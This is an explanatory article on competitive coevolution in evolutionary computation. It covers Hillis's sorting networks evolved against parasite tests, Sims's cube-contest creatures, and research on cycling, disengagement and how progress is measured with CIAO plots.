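# Host–parasite arms races in evolutionary computation: Hillis, Sims and the ways coevolution fails

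## Why did Hillis evolve the tests along with the programs?

Competitive coevolution is a branch of evolutionary computation, a family of computer search methods that imitate natural selection. Ordinarily the programmer fixes a problem and candidate solutions evolve to score well on it. In competitive coevolution, an individual's score depends on opponents or tests that are also evolving, so the problem changes as the solutions improve. Researchers took the idea from biology, where parasites evolve to exploit their hosts and hosts evolve to resist them. In the best-known early example, *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure* (1990), the computer designer Daniel Hillis used number-sorting programs as hosts and test cases as parasites. Four years later, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures, including their bodies, by making them compete for a cube.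 Researchers hoped that competition would keep producing harder problems and better solutions without anyone having to write either. Many of the systems stalled or cycled through the same strategies, and much of the later research is about why.

### Genetic algorithms and the borrowed biology

Most of this work uses a genetic algorithm, whose theory John Holland set out in 1975. The algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, each written as a string of symbols that serves as its genome. It gives every candidate a fitness, the score that determines which candidates reproduce. Selection then removes many of the low scorers. Recombination joins part of one survivor's string to part of another's, mutation changes a few symbols at random, and the resulting strings form the next generation. The programmer has to be able to score a solution but doesn't need to know in advance what a good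 one looks like.

The classic problem is the local optimum, a solution that any small change makes worse, even though a much better one exists further away. A population that reaches a local optimum tends to stay there, because selection removes the worse solutions it would have to pass through to leave.

Fitness in nature has no fixed standard. The evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen argued in 1973 that a species' surroundings consist largely of other species, which are adapting too. He had found that within a given group of organisms, a lineage's risk of extinction stays about the same however long it has survived, as if adaptation never made it safer for long. He named the idea after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that it takes all the running one can do to keep in the same place. In evolutionary computation, the Red Queen effect means that each side's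 adaptation changes the other's fitness, so scores can stay flat or fall while both sides improve.

In 1979, Richard Dawkins and John Krebs worked out the related idea of an arms race, in which each side's improvement selects for a counter-improvement in the other. Faster foxes select for faster rabbits, which in turn select for faster foxes. Dawkins and Krebs described four possible long-run outcomes: one side drives the other extinct, one side reaches its own optimum and so keeps the other from reaching its, both settle at a mutual local optimum, or the two run through an endless cycle. None of these is the unlimited improvement that many people later hoped to get from arms races in computers.

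Biologists also distinguish escalating arms races from fluctuating selection, in which parasites adapt to the most common host type, a rarer type then takes over, and the parasites adapt to that one in turn. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* describes models in which each host genotype has a matching parasite genotype and their coevolution produces regular cycles or chaos. Hosts in such a model may be no better than their distant ancestors. Hillis's biological source was W. D. Hamilton, who argued that parasites keep their hosts genetically diverse, so the idea Hillis borrowed was as much about constant turnover as about escalation.

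### Sorting networks

A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons that puts any set of numbers in order. The numbers can be pictured on parallel lines. A comparator joins two of the lines and swaps their numbers if the larger is on top. Sorting networks suit hardware because the order of the comparisons never depends on the data. *Depth-13 Sorting Networks for 28 Channels* (2025) lists graphics processors, programmable chips and cryptographic protocols among their uses.

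Dobbelaere's *Smallest and fastest sorting networks for a given number of inputs* gives a network for four inputs with five comparators. With the lines numbered from the top, it compares lines 1 and 3, then 2 and 4, then 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, and finally 2 and 3. These comparisons turn the input 4, 2, 3, 1 into 3, 2, 4, 1; then 3, 1, 4, 2; then 1, 3, 4, 2; then 1, 3, 2, 4; and finally 1, 2, 3, 4.

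A network that sorts every list of 0s and 1s will sort any list of numbers, so a sixteen-input network can be checked with 2^16, or 65,536, tests instead of the roughly 21 trillion possible orderings of sixteen numbers. To see why, suppose a network fails on some list, so that a larger number *x* comes out above a smaller one. Replace every number in the input that is at least *x* with 1, and every smaller number with 0. A comparator always puts the smaller value on top, and the replacement never reverses an order, so the 0s and 1s come out where the numbers they replaced came out. A 1 therefore comes out above a 0, which means the network also fails on a list of 0s and 1s.

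The small network also shows why the choice of tests matters. Without its last comparator, the remaining four still sort 14 of the 16 possible lists of 0s and 1s, failing only on 1010 and 0101. The broken network would pass a test of three randomly drawn lists about two times in three.

Sorting networks with sixteen inputs made a good target because researchers had already been wrong about how small one could be. In 1962 R. C. Bose and R. J. Nelson had a network of 65 exchanges and conjectured that it was the best possible. In 1964 Kenneth Batcher, and independently Robert Floyd and Donald Knuth, found one with 63. In 1969 G. Shapiro found one with 62, and later that year M. W. Green built one by hand with 60.

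### Networks as hosts, tests as parasites

Hillis searched among short networks for those that sorted the largest share of inputs, so a network that sorted only some of them still got partial credit. He could also have searched among working networks for shorter and shorter ones, but almost any mutation of a working network breaks it.

Each genome had fifteen pairs of chromosomes, in imitation of organisms that carry two copies of every gene. Each chromosome encoded four exchanges as pairs of line numbers, so a genome had sixty positions. If the two copies agreed at a position, the network got that exchange once, and if they differed, it got both. Networks therefore ranged from 60 exchanges, as short as Green's, when the copies were identical, to 120 when they differed at every position. Hillis used two copies because trimming a longer working network can be easier than repairing a short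 broken one. The score did not reward short networks, but a parent with two different exchanges at one position might pass on only one of them, and offspring that lacked a crucial exchange sorted badly. As a result, the networks in successful lineages tended to be short.

Most of the shortest known networks for sixteen inputs begin with the same 32 exchanges, which make up more than half of Green's network. Hillis put these exchanges into every genome at the start, so evolution had to find only the rest.

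Hillis arranged the 65,536 networks on a square grid with wraparound edges, using a Connection Machine, a parallel computer with the same number of processors. In each generation the program scored every network on a sample of tests and let the better half breed. Mates came from nearby sites, and their offspring took their places, so a successful design spread slowly and different regions could hold different designs. Mutation affected about one site in a thousand.

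In the runs without parasites, the tests were a random sample. Typically one good design, or a few equally good ones, turned up early and spread until they filled the grid. Where two designs met, crosses between them failed, and once these borders formed, progress usually stopped. The best network had 65 exchanges, no better than Bose and Nelson's.

Hillis saw two faults in these runs. The population got stuck on local optima, and most of the testing was wasted. After a few generations, nearly every surviving network passed nearly every test, so the results rarely showed which networks were better. He also couldn't choose hard tests beforehand, because which tests are hard depends on which networks have evolved, and even on where they are in the grid.

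So Hillis let the tests evolve as a second population on the same grid, in which each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test cases. He scored each network on the tests at its own site, and each parasite on how many of those tests the network failed. Parasites bred, recombined and mutated by the same procedure as their host networks.

Hillis gave two reasons why evolving the tests should help. First, when much of the population shares an imperfect design, a parasite that exposes its flaw succeeds against many networks and multiplies. The design's fitness drops, other designs spread, and the population leaves the local optimum. Hillis compared the process to waves of epidemic and immunity. Second, less testing is wasted, because parasites that expose no flaws leave few descendants and the tests in use at any time are mostly ones that some network fails. Each network then needs only a handful of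 tests, so each generation takes less computation and the computer can run more generations.

The best network from the runs with parasites had 61 exchanges, which beat the 65 reached without parasites and Shapiro's 62, but not Green's 60. Sorting networks are easy to compare because anyone can count the exchanges and run all the tests. There is no such independent measure when two evolving opponents are tested only against each other.

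Green's total of 60 exchanges is still the smallest known for sixteen inputs. Dobbelaere's catalogue, in a copy from November 2025, gives 57 as the proved lower bound, so a network of 57, 58 or 59 exchanges remains possible. Dobbelaere's search program also reached 60, with a network whose last three layers are identical to Green's. OEIS's *Minimal number of comparisons needed for n-element sorting network* lists 60 as a conjectured minimum. According to *Optimal sorting networks*, as of August 2026 mathematicians have proved the minimal size only for networks of up to 12 inputs.

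### How much of the gain came from the parasites?

The 1990 paper offers less evidence than its title suggests. It compares the best single network from each method, without reporting how many runs there were or how much they varied. Hillis writes that the parasites gave "consistently better and faster results", but a reader can't check how consistently. Runs without parasites also lasted only up to 5,000 generations, while runs with them lasted tens of thousands. Hillis would presumably reply that runs with fixed scoring got stuck after a few hundred generations, so running them longer wouldn't have helped. That may well be right, though he reports it only as an observation.

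Hillis had also tried changing the tests over time, and from place to place, without evolving them, but he described only the evolving tests because they gave the most interesting results. Perhaps any steady change of tests would have produced much of the improvement. Runs with and without parasites both used the grid, so it can't explain the difference between 65 and 61 by itself, but the parasites may have been useful only because of it.

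Pagie and Mitchell, in *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search* (2002), kept the grid fixed and varied the source of the tests. Their hosts were rules for a cellular automaton, a ring of 149 cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends on its own value and those of its three neighbours on either side. A good rule turns the whole ring to 1s if most cells started as 1s, and to 0s otherwise. This is hard because each cell's new value depends on only seven cells. Crude rules always give the same answer and are right half the time. Better rules spread any long block of equal cells until it fills the ring, and they score between 0.55 and 0.72. The best rules pass moving patterns along the ring as signals and score 0.72 or more.

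Each site on a 30 by 30 grid held one rule and one starting pattern, and the program scored each rule on the nine patterns at and around its site. In one version the patterns evolved, and in the other the program drew new ones at random every generation. Each version ran 100 times, for 5,000 generations per run. A rule of the best kind appeared in 86 of the runs with evolving patterns and 2 of the runs with random ones.

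Pagie and Mitchell also saw how this happened. While block-spreading rules dominated, the pattern population filled up with patterns that defeat those rules because they contain deceptive blocks, such as an improbably long run of 1s in a ring of mostly 0s. To test this explanation, they ran a third version in which only the proportion of 1s could evolve and the computer reshuffled the cells each time, so that no deceptive block could persist. Success fell to 23 runs in 100. That is strong evidence for the mechanism in Hillis's first argument. The rate was still higher than 2 in 100, which suggests that evolving the difficulty of the tests helps even without deceptive blocks.

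Evolved tests helped more runs produce signal-passing rules, but left those rules slightly overfitted to the tests used in evolution. The best signal-passing rules from each run scored 0.76 on average when they had evolved against deceptive patterns, compared with 0.80 in the shuffled version. The patterns were also not pure adversaries, because Pagie and Mitchell weighted the patterns' rewards towards easier cases.

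Pagie and Mitchell recount earlier experiments on the same task by Pagie and Paulien Hogeweg. Good rules evolved when individuals stayed in place on the grid. When Pagie and Hogeweg continually shuffled the individuals around the grid, the populations cycled. Patterns rich in 1s gave way to patterns rich in 0s and back again, and the rules swung between always answering 1 and always answering 0.

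Werfel, Mitchell and Crutchfield (2000), in *Resource Sharing and Coevolution in Evolving Cellular Automata*, used populations of 200 and no grid. They accepted, from Jan Paredis's work and their own earlier trials, that evolving the tests alone never produced a high-scoring rule on this problem, which is worse than using random tests. They therefore combined evolving tests with resource sharing, a scoring scheme that divides the credit for each test among all the hosts that pass it, so a host gets more credit for passing a test that few others pass. In 50 runs per method, 29% of the runs with neither technique reached a score of 0.7, against 43% with resource sharing alone and 47% with both. They concluded that resource sharing accounted for most of the improvement. At the stricter threshold of 0.8, though, the figures were 6%, 10% and 27%, so evolving the tests did help produce higher-scoring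 rules once another mechanism was keeping the population diverse.

The most thorough attempt to test the method's parts separately is Nathan Williams's 2004 master's thesis, *An Examination of Coevolutionary Learning*. It used a task from an earlier study by Pagie and Hogeweg. The hosts were formulas that had to match a target function at 676 points, and each parasite was one of the points. Each population had 2,500 members on a 50 by 50 grid. A run succeeded if, within 500 generations, it produced a formula that came within 0.01 of the target at every point and then survived for 50 generations. Williams ran each of five versions 50 times.

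| What the program scored each formula on | Successful runs out of 50 |
|---|---|
| The nine evolving points at and around its site | 39 |
| All 2,500 evolving points on the grid | 26 |
| Nine points drawn at random | 7 |
| All 676 points, with resource sharing | 6 |
| All 676 points, weighted equally | 0 |

Scoring formulas on every point worked worst. Evolution made small refinements to the formulas, and the population soon lost its variety. Random samples of nine points did somewhat better with a small fraction of the testing, which supports Hillis's view that a few tests can be enough. But evolving the nine points raised the successes from 7 to 39, so changing the tests at random was less effective than evolving them, at least on this problem. Diversity doesn't explain the gain either, since resource sharing also kept the population varied but succeeded only 6 times.

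Williams treats the drop from 39 to 26, when every formula faced all the parasites, as a measure of what locality contributes. In those runs the parasites kept returning to points they had left, which suggests that the hosts were losing their ability to handle them. But the change also raised the number of tests each formula faced from nine to 2,500, and the other rows of the table show that the number of tests matters too. Selection and breeding stayed local in all five versions, so the thesis contains no run in which hosts and parasites evolved without a grid.

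Success rates in this work can also depend on small choices. Pagie and Hogeweg's original study had 9 successes in 20 with evolving points and 7 in 20 with random ones, hardly a difference. Williams traced the original study's lower rate for coevolution to the parasites' starting positions. The original study placed them all at a single central point, while he scattered them. When he used the original setting, he got about the original rate. Even with Pagie's help, he never found out why random points did so much worse for him than in the original study.

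A later study of the same sort of task, *The role of speciation in spatial coevolutionary function approximation* (2007), accepts that space can dramatically improve the success of coevolution but says the process is not yet fully understood. It examines the role of speciation, the splitting of a population into separate groups, and of the patterns that form across the grid. In Hillis's runs without parasites, populations had also split, with rival designs holding separate regions and crosses between them failing. Progress usually stopped once the borders had formed, so splitting alone is evidently not enough to sustain it.

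## How can anyone tell whether two evolving opponents are improving?

When Sims made simulated creatures compete for a cube, he had no independent measure like Hillis's count of exchanges, so a high score could mean that a creature was good or that its opponent was bad.

### Creatures competing for a cube

Sims put a cube in the middle of a simulated world with gravity, collisions and friction. Two creatures started on opposite sides and had eight seconds to get control of the cube. Each began behind a plane that sloped up and away from the cube, so taller creatures had to start further back and couldn't win just by toppling onto it.

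The creatures were built of rectangular blocks, and both their bodies and their nervous systems evolved. The genome was a directed graph, a set of nodes linked by arrows. Each node described one block, including its size and the type of joint connecting it to the previous block. Each arrow specified the next block's position, angle and scale. To build a creature, the program started at a root node and followed the arrows. Two arrows from a body node to the same leg node produced two legs from a single description. An arrow from a node back to itself produced a chain of similar blocks, and a number in the node limited the chain's length.

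Each node contains a smaller graph that describes the nerves of that block. Sensors measure joint angles, contact with other surfaces, and the directions of the cube and the opponent. Their signals pass through "neurons" that add, multiply, compare or generate waves, and the results set the forces at the joint. Because the nerves belong to the node, every copy of a leg includes a copy of the circuit that moves it, so one mutation can lengthen all the legs or change how they all move. Neighbouring blocks can exchange signals, and a separate group of neurons, copied only once, can coordinate the whole body.

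The score depended on the distance from the centre of the cube to the nearest point of each creature at the end of the contest. If these distances are d1 and d2, the two scores are

f1 = 1 + (d2 − d1)/(d1 + d2)

f2 = 1 + (d1 − d2)/(d1 + d2)

If the two creatures are at distances of 1 and 3 from the cube, the nearer one scores 1 + 2/4 = 1.5 and the other scores 0.5. If the nearer creature also pushes its opponent out to a distance of 9, its score rises to 1.8, so a creature can raise its score by keeping its opponent away as well as by getting close. When both creatures touched the cube, the program adjusted the distances in favour of the one that surrounded it more.

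The two scores in each of Sims's contests always add up to 2, so the average stays at 1 however much both sides improve. Two clumsy creatures that never reach the cube can tie at 1 each, and so can two excellent ones.

Sims also had to decide which creatures should compete with each other. In a population of 300, pairing every creature with every other takes 44,850 contests per generation. Giving each creature one random opponent takes only 150, but then a poor creature can survive by drawing a worse one. A knockout tournament takes 299 contests and finds a single winner, but the other creatures' scores still depend on the draw. Sims chose to have every creature compete against the best individual of the previous generation. This also takes about 299 contests, and the scores are comparable because every creature faces the same competent opponent. But the best individual's strategy can change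 suddenly from one generation to the next, which changes what counts as a good response for the whole population.

Most runs used two species that bred separately and competed only against each other. Sims had tried several patterns of competition with both one and two species, and he judged the results subjectively because, he wrote, there was no simple overall measure of success. Matching every individual against the previous best gave the most "interesting" results, and two species tended to interact in more interesting ways than one. His choice of pattern is therefore not evidence that it produces stronger competitors than the others.

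A typical population had 300 creatures, of which one fifth survived each generation. A run of 100 generations took about four hours on a parallel computer with 32 processors. Matching every creature with every other would have required 150 times as many contests and taken about 25 days at the same speed.

Some creatures stretched out an arm or fell forward to reach the cube, while others rolled, crawled like inchworms or walked on something like legs. The most interesting runs were often those in which both species learned to reach the cube and then began to interfere with each other, by pushing the opponent away, covering the cube, or knocking it aside and following it. Some of these counter-strategies exploited a particular weakness, and the other species overcame them within a few generations by a small change. Others defeated the original strategy for good, and the losing species had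 to find a new strategy to regain the lead.

In some of Sims's runs the lead changed hands many times, and in others one species stayed ahead throughout. In one of the four runs whose scores he plotted, one species succeeded early and the other never found an effective way to counter it. Most creatures did the same thing whatever their opponent did, and only a few could follow the cube they were competing for when it moved, so adaptation happened mostly between generations. Sims's video *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994) includes some of the contests, but it is a selection from many independent runs and gives little idea of a typical one.

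Sims later collected the best creatures from many runs and made them compete. The winner whisked the cube aside with one arm and caught it with the other. It narrowly beat an arm-like creature that used light sensors to track the cube. The tournament ranked these finalists, but it couldn't show whether the species in any one run had kept improving or merely changing.

### Scores that hide progress

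The computer scientist Dave Cliff and the psychologist Geoffrey Miller studied that problem in *Tracking the Red Queen* (1995). They evolved two populations of 100 simulated animals each, one of pursuers and one of evaders, all controlled by neural networks. Each genome was a string of 1,600 bits, and the run lasted 700 generations.

Because the pursuers and evaders were both evolving, their scores against each other could not show on their own whether either had improved. Pursuers in generations 500 to 600 did about as well as those in generations 50 to 100, while the evaders' fitness fell to about 70% of its starting value. On a fixed task, these scores would suggest that the pursuers had not improved in 450 generations and that the evaders had got worse.

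Because of the Red Queen effect, an opponent's score can stay flat or fall even while it improves. Suppose, to simplify, that a pursuer's score depends only on how much faster it is than the evader. If pursuers go from a speed of 3 to 8 while evaders go from 2 to 7, the difference is still 1 and the score doesn't change, although a late pursuer would easily catch an early evader. Evaders' scores can even drop while the evaders get better at escaping. The first evaders have an easy task because their pursuers have random brains and can hardly chase anything, but later evaders face pursuers that have learned to chase.

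The same curves would appear if both populations had stood still after generation 100, or had deteriorated together. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call graphs of such scores over time "effectively meaningless". That is a little strong, since the curves do show which side is currently ahead, but they can't show whether either side has improved.

### Contests with the dead

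Dawkins and Krebs imagined releasing modern predators among prey from the Eocene, some 40 million years ago. If an arms race had made the predators better, they might massacre the prey. Biologists can't usually run this test, but a programmer can, by saving old genomes and pitting them against current opponents.

Cliff and Miller's test does this systematically. After the run, the program matches the best pursuer of each generation against the best evader of the same generation and of every earlier one. The pursuer of generation 5, for example, meets the evaders of generations 0 to 5. The program then does the same for the evaders. Each result becomes a shaded cell in a grid, with the current individual's generation on one axis and its opponent's on the other. The grid is called a CIAO plot, for "current individual versus ancestral opponents". Cliff and Miller returned to it in a later paper,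 *Visualising Co-evolution with CIAO Plots*.

Suppose dark cells mark clear wins by the current individual. If both sides improve steadily, each champion beats its opponents' ancestors, and beats earlier ones by wider margins. The plot is then light where the opponents are contemporaries and darkens smoothly as the time between them grows.

Cycling produces diagonal stripes of wins and losses in the grid. If both populations repeat themselves every 40 generations, a champion might beat the opponents of 10 generations ago but lose to those of 30 generations ago. Its successors will have much the same record at the same intervals, and cells that represent the same interval lie along a diagonal. Limited memory would produce a single dark band near the main diagonal that fades further back, because champions can beat recent opponents but the population has lost whatever once worked against older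 ones.

Cliff and Miller's plots are among 22 that Cartlidge and Bullock found in the literature, none of which has regular diagonal stripes. Cliff and Miller's pursuers and evaders were therefore probably not cycling regularly, though irregular cycling is harder to rule out. They also show only one run, and evolutionary runs with the same settings can turn out very differently, as Sims's did.

The test can take more computation than the run it measures. A run with 200 individuals, each evaluated once per generation, takes 140,000 evaluations over 700 generations. Matching all 700 pursuer champions with all 700 evader champions, which covers both plots, takes 700², or 490,000, three and a half times as many. The ratio gets worse in longer runs because the number of test contests grows with the square of the number of generations. In *The Road to Everywhere*, Miconi (2007) uses only every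 tenth champion. For a run of 700 generations, that would leave 4,900 contests but would miss changes that come and go within a few generations.

Cliff and Miller also compared the genomes directly, which requires no contests. The Hamming distance between two strings of bits is the number of positions at which they differ, so 10110 and 10011 have a distance of 2. An ancestral Hamming map shows this distance between the genome of each generation and those of its ancestors. If a population returns to an old design, its distance from the generations that had that design shrinks again. Two unrelated random strings of 1,600 bits differ at about 800 positions, so a close match with a remote ancestor is unlikely to be chance.

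The maps are less useful for detecting progress. Many different genomes can produce the same behaviour, so a population can return to an old strategy without returning to the old genomes. Bits that have no effect also drift at random, which increases the distance between genomes even when behaviour hasn't changed. The maps can show that genomes have changed or returned to an earlier state, but the contests are still needed to tell whether the population plays any better.

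### Stripes, tartan and drift

Cartlidge and Bullock tested how well CIAO plots reveal cycling on a game where they could be fairly sure it would occur. They evolved two populations to play rock–paper–scissors, where every move loses to another. In the first experiment, each genome was three numbers, the probabilities of playing rock, paper and scissors. The populations chased each other round the three moves about once every 40 generations. The plot had diagonal stripes, which became striking after the researchers blurred the image and traced its main contours.

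In the second experiment, each player was a small machine whose next move depended on its opponent's previous moves. The populations still cycled, but at an irregular pace, because a mutation that produced the right counter-move could appear immediately or after a long wait. One population kept losing to paper for about 14 generations before its best player switched to scissors. The plot was a patchwork of rectangles, which Cartlidge and Bullock call tartan, instead of the earlier clear stripes.

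The third experiment used the same machines, with parents chosen at random regardless of score. The plot again showed a tartan pattern, although selection was no longer pushing the populations round a cycle or in any other direction.

Tartan was the most common pattern among the 22 published plots: 10 were tartan, 8 showed progress and 4 showed no progress. Cartlidge and Bullock's third experiment shows that drift alone can produce a tartan plot, although some researchers had taken such plots as support for cycling. The two cases are hard to tell apart by eye. A finer analysis might still separate them, because Cartlidge and Bullock describe one representative run of each experiment and didn't measure how far the tartan plots differed.

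A record of particular events did separate them. In the second experiment, Cartlidge and Bullock marked each time the best player in one population mostly played rock and each time the best player in the other mostly played paper. Whenever rock appeared, paper followed, although on two of eight occasions paper appeared without rock before it. Under random drift, the events came in no particular order. The same approach should work elsewhere, but the researcher has to know which events to look for, which is easy with three moves and much harder with neural networks that steer pursuers and evaders.

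### Better against whom?

Even a perfectly smooth CIAO plot doesn't settle whether a contestant has improved because, as Miconi points out, one contestant is better than another only relative to some set of opponents. If player A beats everyone except Z, and Z loses to everyone except A, hardly anyone would call Z the better player, even though Z wins their match. A fair comparison needs a common set of opponents and a rule for combining the results, such as the average score.

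Miconi distinguishes three kinds of progress according to which opponents are considered. Local progress means new individuals do better than their ancestors against the current opponents. Historical progress means they do better against all opponents met so far in the run, and global progress means they do better against all possible opponents.

If a new pursuer catches 8 of the 10 current evaders and its ancestor would have caught 5, the pursuers have made local progress. But if the new pursuer catches 60 of the run's 100 past evader champions and its ancestor catches 75, they have made no historical progress. Even if the new pursuer catches all 100, an evader that never arose in this run might escape it easily.

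Selection acts only on local differences, which in Sims's scheme are differences in performance against a single opponent. In one of Miconi's runs of the cube contest, one population produced a champion that could beat every champion he sampled from the other population, including later ones. A creature that did slightly better against the current opponent soon replaced it, and the other population then found a strategy that beat the replacement.

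A CIAO plot can expose such a loss because it includes matches against old opponents, but it measures historical progress. Miconi compares inferring global progress from it to the familiar machine-learning mistake of testing a program on its training examples. The two populations have trained each other, so good results between them may not carry over to other opponents. A very large improvement against the run's past opponents is still some evidence of general improvement, but smaller differences may mean little.

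The remedy is to bring in opponents from other runs, as Miconi and Channon did in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*. In Miconi's example, several champions of one population had beaten all 50 opponents sampled from their own run. When he added the champions of a second run, making 150 opponents in all, two of the first run's champions beat nearly all of them, while others with the same perfect record against their own run did much worse. The first run's plot could not have shown that difference. Sims had earlier held a tournament between the winners of different runs, but he used it to compare finished creatures, not to follow a population through time.

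*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) adopts Miconi's three kinds of progress and estimates the global kind by testing against opponents from independent runs. It also treats success against opponents from later generations of the same run as an indication of global progress. This evidence is weaker because later opponents descend from earlier ones and may have inherited the same behaviors.

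Opponents from other runs are more independent, but they are still only a sample. They usually come from the same algorithm and the same kind of genome, so they may all miss the same strategies, and a strategy that no run finds will never appear in the test. Testing against every possible opponent is not feasible either. The genomes in Cliff and Miller's experiment had 1,600 bits, which allows 2^1600 possible opponents, a number with 482 digits.

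## Why do coevolving populations cycle, lose contact or settle for mediocre play?

In *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (2001), Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack designed a game simple enough to show who is better without testing a player against every possible opponent. Each individual is a number, or a short list of numbers, and higher numbers are better. The experimenter can therefore see the true quality of every individual, while the evolutionary algorithm receives only the result of each contest. If the numbers fall while individuals keep winning, the experimenter knows that coevolution has gone wrong.

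The numbers game has three versions. In the simplest, each individual is a string of 100 bits, its number is the count of 1s, and the higher number wins. In the other two, each individual has several numbers, which can be thought of as separate skills. One version compares players only on the skill where they differ most, and the other only on the skill where they differ least. An individual's score is the share of a random sample of opponents that it beats.

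Watson and Pollack got coevolving populations to fail at tasks that an ordinary genetic algorithm rewarding high numbers would solve easily. The failures were disengagement in the single-number game, focusing in the largest-difference game and cycling in the smallest-difference game.

### Cycling

In the smallest-difference game with two skills, a mutant with the numbers (1,6) can take over a population of players with (4,5). They differ by 3 on the first number and by 1 on the second, so only the second counts, and 6 beats 5. A mutant with (2,4) can then replace (1,6), because the smaller difference is now on the first number, and 2 beats 1. Each mutant beats the players it replaces, yet (2,4) is worse than (4,5) on both numbers. If (4,5) turns up again, it will beat (2,4), and the sequence can repeat.

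This is intransitivity, and it also occurs in nature. *Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004) recounts a six-year study of side-blotched lizards in which the proportions of orange, blue and yellow males rose and fell in turn. Orange males overpower blue ones, blue males guard their mates against yellow ones, and yellow males sneak into the large territories of orange ones.

Intransitivity doesn't always stop progress, though. In *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, Funes and Pujals analysed the simplest coevolving system they could think of, a single individual that is replaced whenever a random mutant beats it. They proved that its long-run direction depends on the average of all the winning steps. In the smallest-difference game, half of the winning mutants are better on both numbers, while the rest gain a little on one and lose more on the other, as (1,6) and (2,4)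 did. If mutations are drawn evenly from within a circle of radius 1, the average winning step is about +0.12 on each number, compared with +0.30 in a game where the higher total wins. The lineage often slips back, but it improves on average and eventually surpasses its ancestors.

The result is worse if the numbers have a ceiling. As the lineage approaches the best possible point, fewer and fewer mutants can be better on both numbers, but many can still be slightly better on one and much worse on the other. Funes and Pujals proved that the lineage never settles at the optimum. They also describe a perfectly balanced game, in which the winning steps cancel out and the lineage wanders at random. Larger populations don't help in that game, but such an exact balance should be very rare.

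*Intransitivity in Coevolution* (2004) notes that cycling can also happen in transitive games. A population that faces only its current opponents can lose a skill they don't test, and then have to rediscover it when the opponents change.

Nolfi and Floreano's *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (1998) simulated predators and prey, modelled on a small wheeled robot, in a walled arena 47 centimetres across. The predator had a camera. The prey was twice as fast but had only short-range sensors, with gaps at its rear left and right. The predator won if it touched the prey before time ran out. Each population had 100 robots, and each robot met the best opponents of the ten previous generations. Nolfi and Floreano then tested the best robot of each generation against the best opponents from the whole run. Averaged over ten runs of 100 generations, performance did not rise.

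The robots kept returning to the same few strategies. Predators that chased could catch prey that stayed still near a wall. Fast-moving prey could outrun the chasers, but they tended to run into predators that waited in place. Waiting predators never caught prey that stayed still. In the best run, the prey adopted fast movement in generation 21, dropped it after 15 generations, and returned to it in generations 58 and 98. The predators first waited in generation 10, switched to chasing after 28 generations, and went back to waiting in generation 57.

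The real pattern was less tidy, since the predators shifted gradually from chasing to waiting. A follow-up experiment gives better evidence for the explanation. Nolfi and Floreano suspected that the prey, which could barely see, could not refine a strategy and could only swap it for another. They gave the prey a camera with a 240-degree view and left the other settings unchanged. Both populations then improved significantly over the run, although the prey usually won. At least in this system, the length of an arms race depended on what the robots could sense as well as on the rules of the contest.

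### Disengagement

Selection works only if scores differ. Suppose three hosts in the single-number game have the numbers 40, 45 and 50, and each meets three parasites.

| Host's number | Wins against parasites with 38, 43 and 48 | Wins against parasites with 60, 65 and 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 0 |
| 45 | 2 | 0 |
| 50 | 3 | 0 |

The scores rank the hosts correctly against the weaker parasites, but against the stronger ones every host scores 0 and every parasite scores 3, so the algorithm has to choose parents at random on both sides. Something like this may have happened in Sims's one-sided runs, where one species never learned to counter the other.

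Ordinary selection also tends to make the problem worse. When most parasites win every contest, only the few that still lose to some hosts can show which hosts are better. These parasites have the lowest scores, so they leave the fewest offspring and, as Cartlidge points out, selection removes them just when the hosts need them most.

Once the populations lose contact, only mutation changes them. If a mutation is equally likely to write a 1 or a 0, a population without selection drifts towards 50 ones out of 100, however good it was before. In *Caring versus Sharing*, Cartlidge and Bullock gave the parasites an advantage by making 75% of their mutations write a 1, while the hosts' mutations stayed even. Each population had 25 members, all starting with no 1s, and each individual met five random opponents. In a typical run, the populations lost contact around generation 150 for about 25 generations,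 and again from about generation 250 to 500. Meanwhile, the hosts drifted towards 50 ones and the parasites towards 75, which kept them apart until a chance run of mutations closed the gap. When Cartlidge raised the parasites' bias to 90%, the populations typically lost contact within 50 generations and did not regain it.

The remedy is to stop rewarding parasites for winning everything. Cartlidge and Bullock call this reduced virulence, after the way real parasites can become milder. The myxoma virus killed more than 99% of infected rabbits when Australia introduced it in 1950, but less deadly strains later spread, because a rabbit that survives longer has more time to pass the virus on. In the algorithm, a parasite's fitness is

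f(x, λ) = 2x/λ − x²/λ²

Here x is the parasite's score divided by the highest score of any parasite in that generation, and λ, which the experimenter sets between 0.5 and 1, is the value of x that gives the highest fitness. Suppose λ is 0.75 and the best parasite beats all five of its hosts. Its x is 1, so its fitness is 2.67 − 1.78 = 0.89. A parasite that beats four of its five hosts has an x of 0.8 and a fitness just under 1, so it is fitter than the one that beats all five. At λ = 1 every extra win raises fitness, as in ordinary coevolution, and at λ = 0.5 a parasite with the top score has a fitness of 0.

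With λ at 0.75, the two populations in the typical bit-counting runs stayed in contact, even with the 90% bias, and both reached higher numbers than they would have by drifting. The method prevents disengagement but does not reverse it. When Cartlidge started 30 runs with the populations already apart, the value of λ did not affect how long they took to regain contact.

Going easy on the hosts can also leave them weaker. Cartlidge measured this effect by making a single population compete against itself, so that loss of contact was very unlikely. Over 30 runs, the average number of 1s reached 99.1 with λ at 1, 94.8 at 0.75 and only 75.1 at 0.5. The best setting is therefore the harshest one that keeps the two sides in contact, and an experimenter will rarely know it in advance. Cartlidge also tried adjusting λ during the run, according to how varied the scores were. That restored the average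 to about 99 in the same test, but on sorting networks it did no better than a fixed value.

Cartlidge evolved sorting networks of 45 comparators for 13 inputs, the smallest size then known, against parasites that each carried 40 lists. He ran each setting 30 times, with populations of 25 to 225, and measured the share of all possible inputs that the best network could sort. Without a grid, reduced virulence did significantly better than ordinary coevolution, especially in small populations. Ordinary coevolution was no better than random tests until the population reached 100.

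The advantage in small populations fits the theory, since one side is more likely to win every contest when there are few contestants. Cartlidge and Bullock found the same pattern in *Learning lessons from the common cold* with an earlier scoring rule, which rewarded parasites most when the hosts won a quarter of their contests. They call their results suggestive but not conclusive, because sorting networks are hard to analyse and something other than disengagement could be holding the hosts back.

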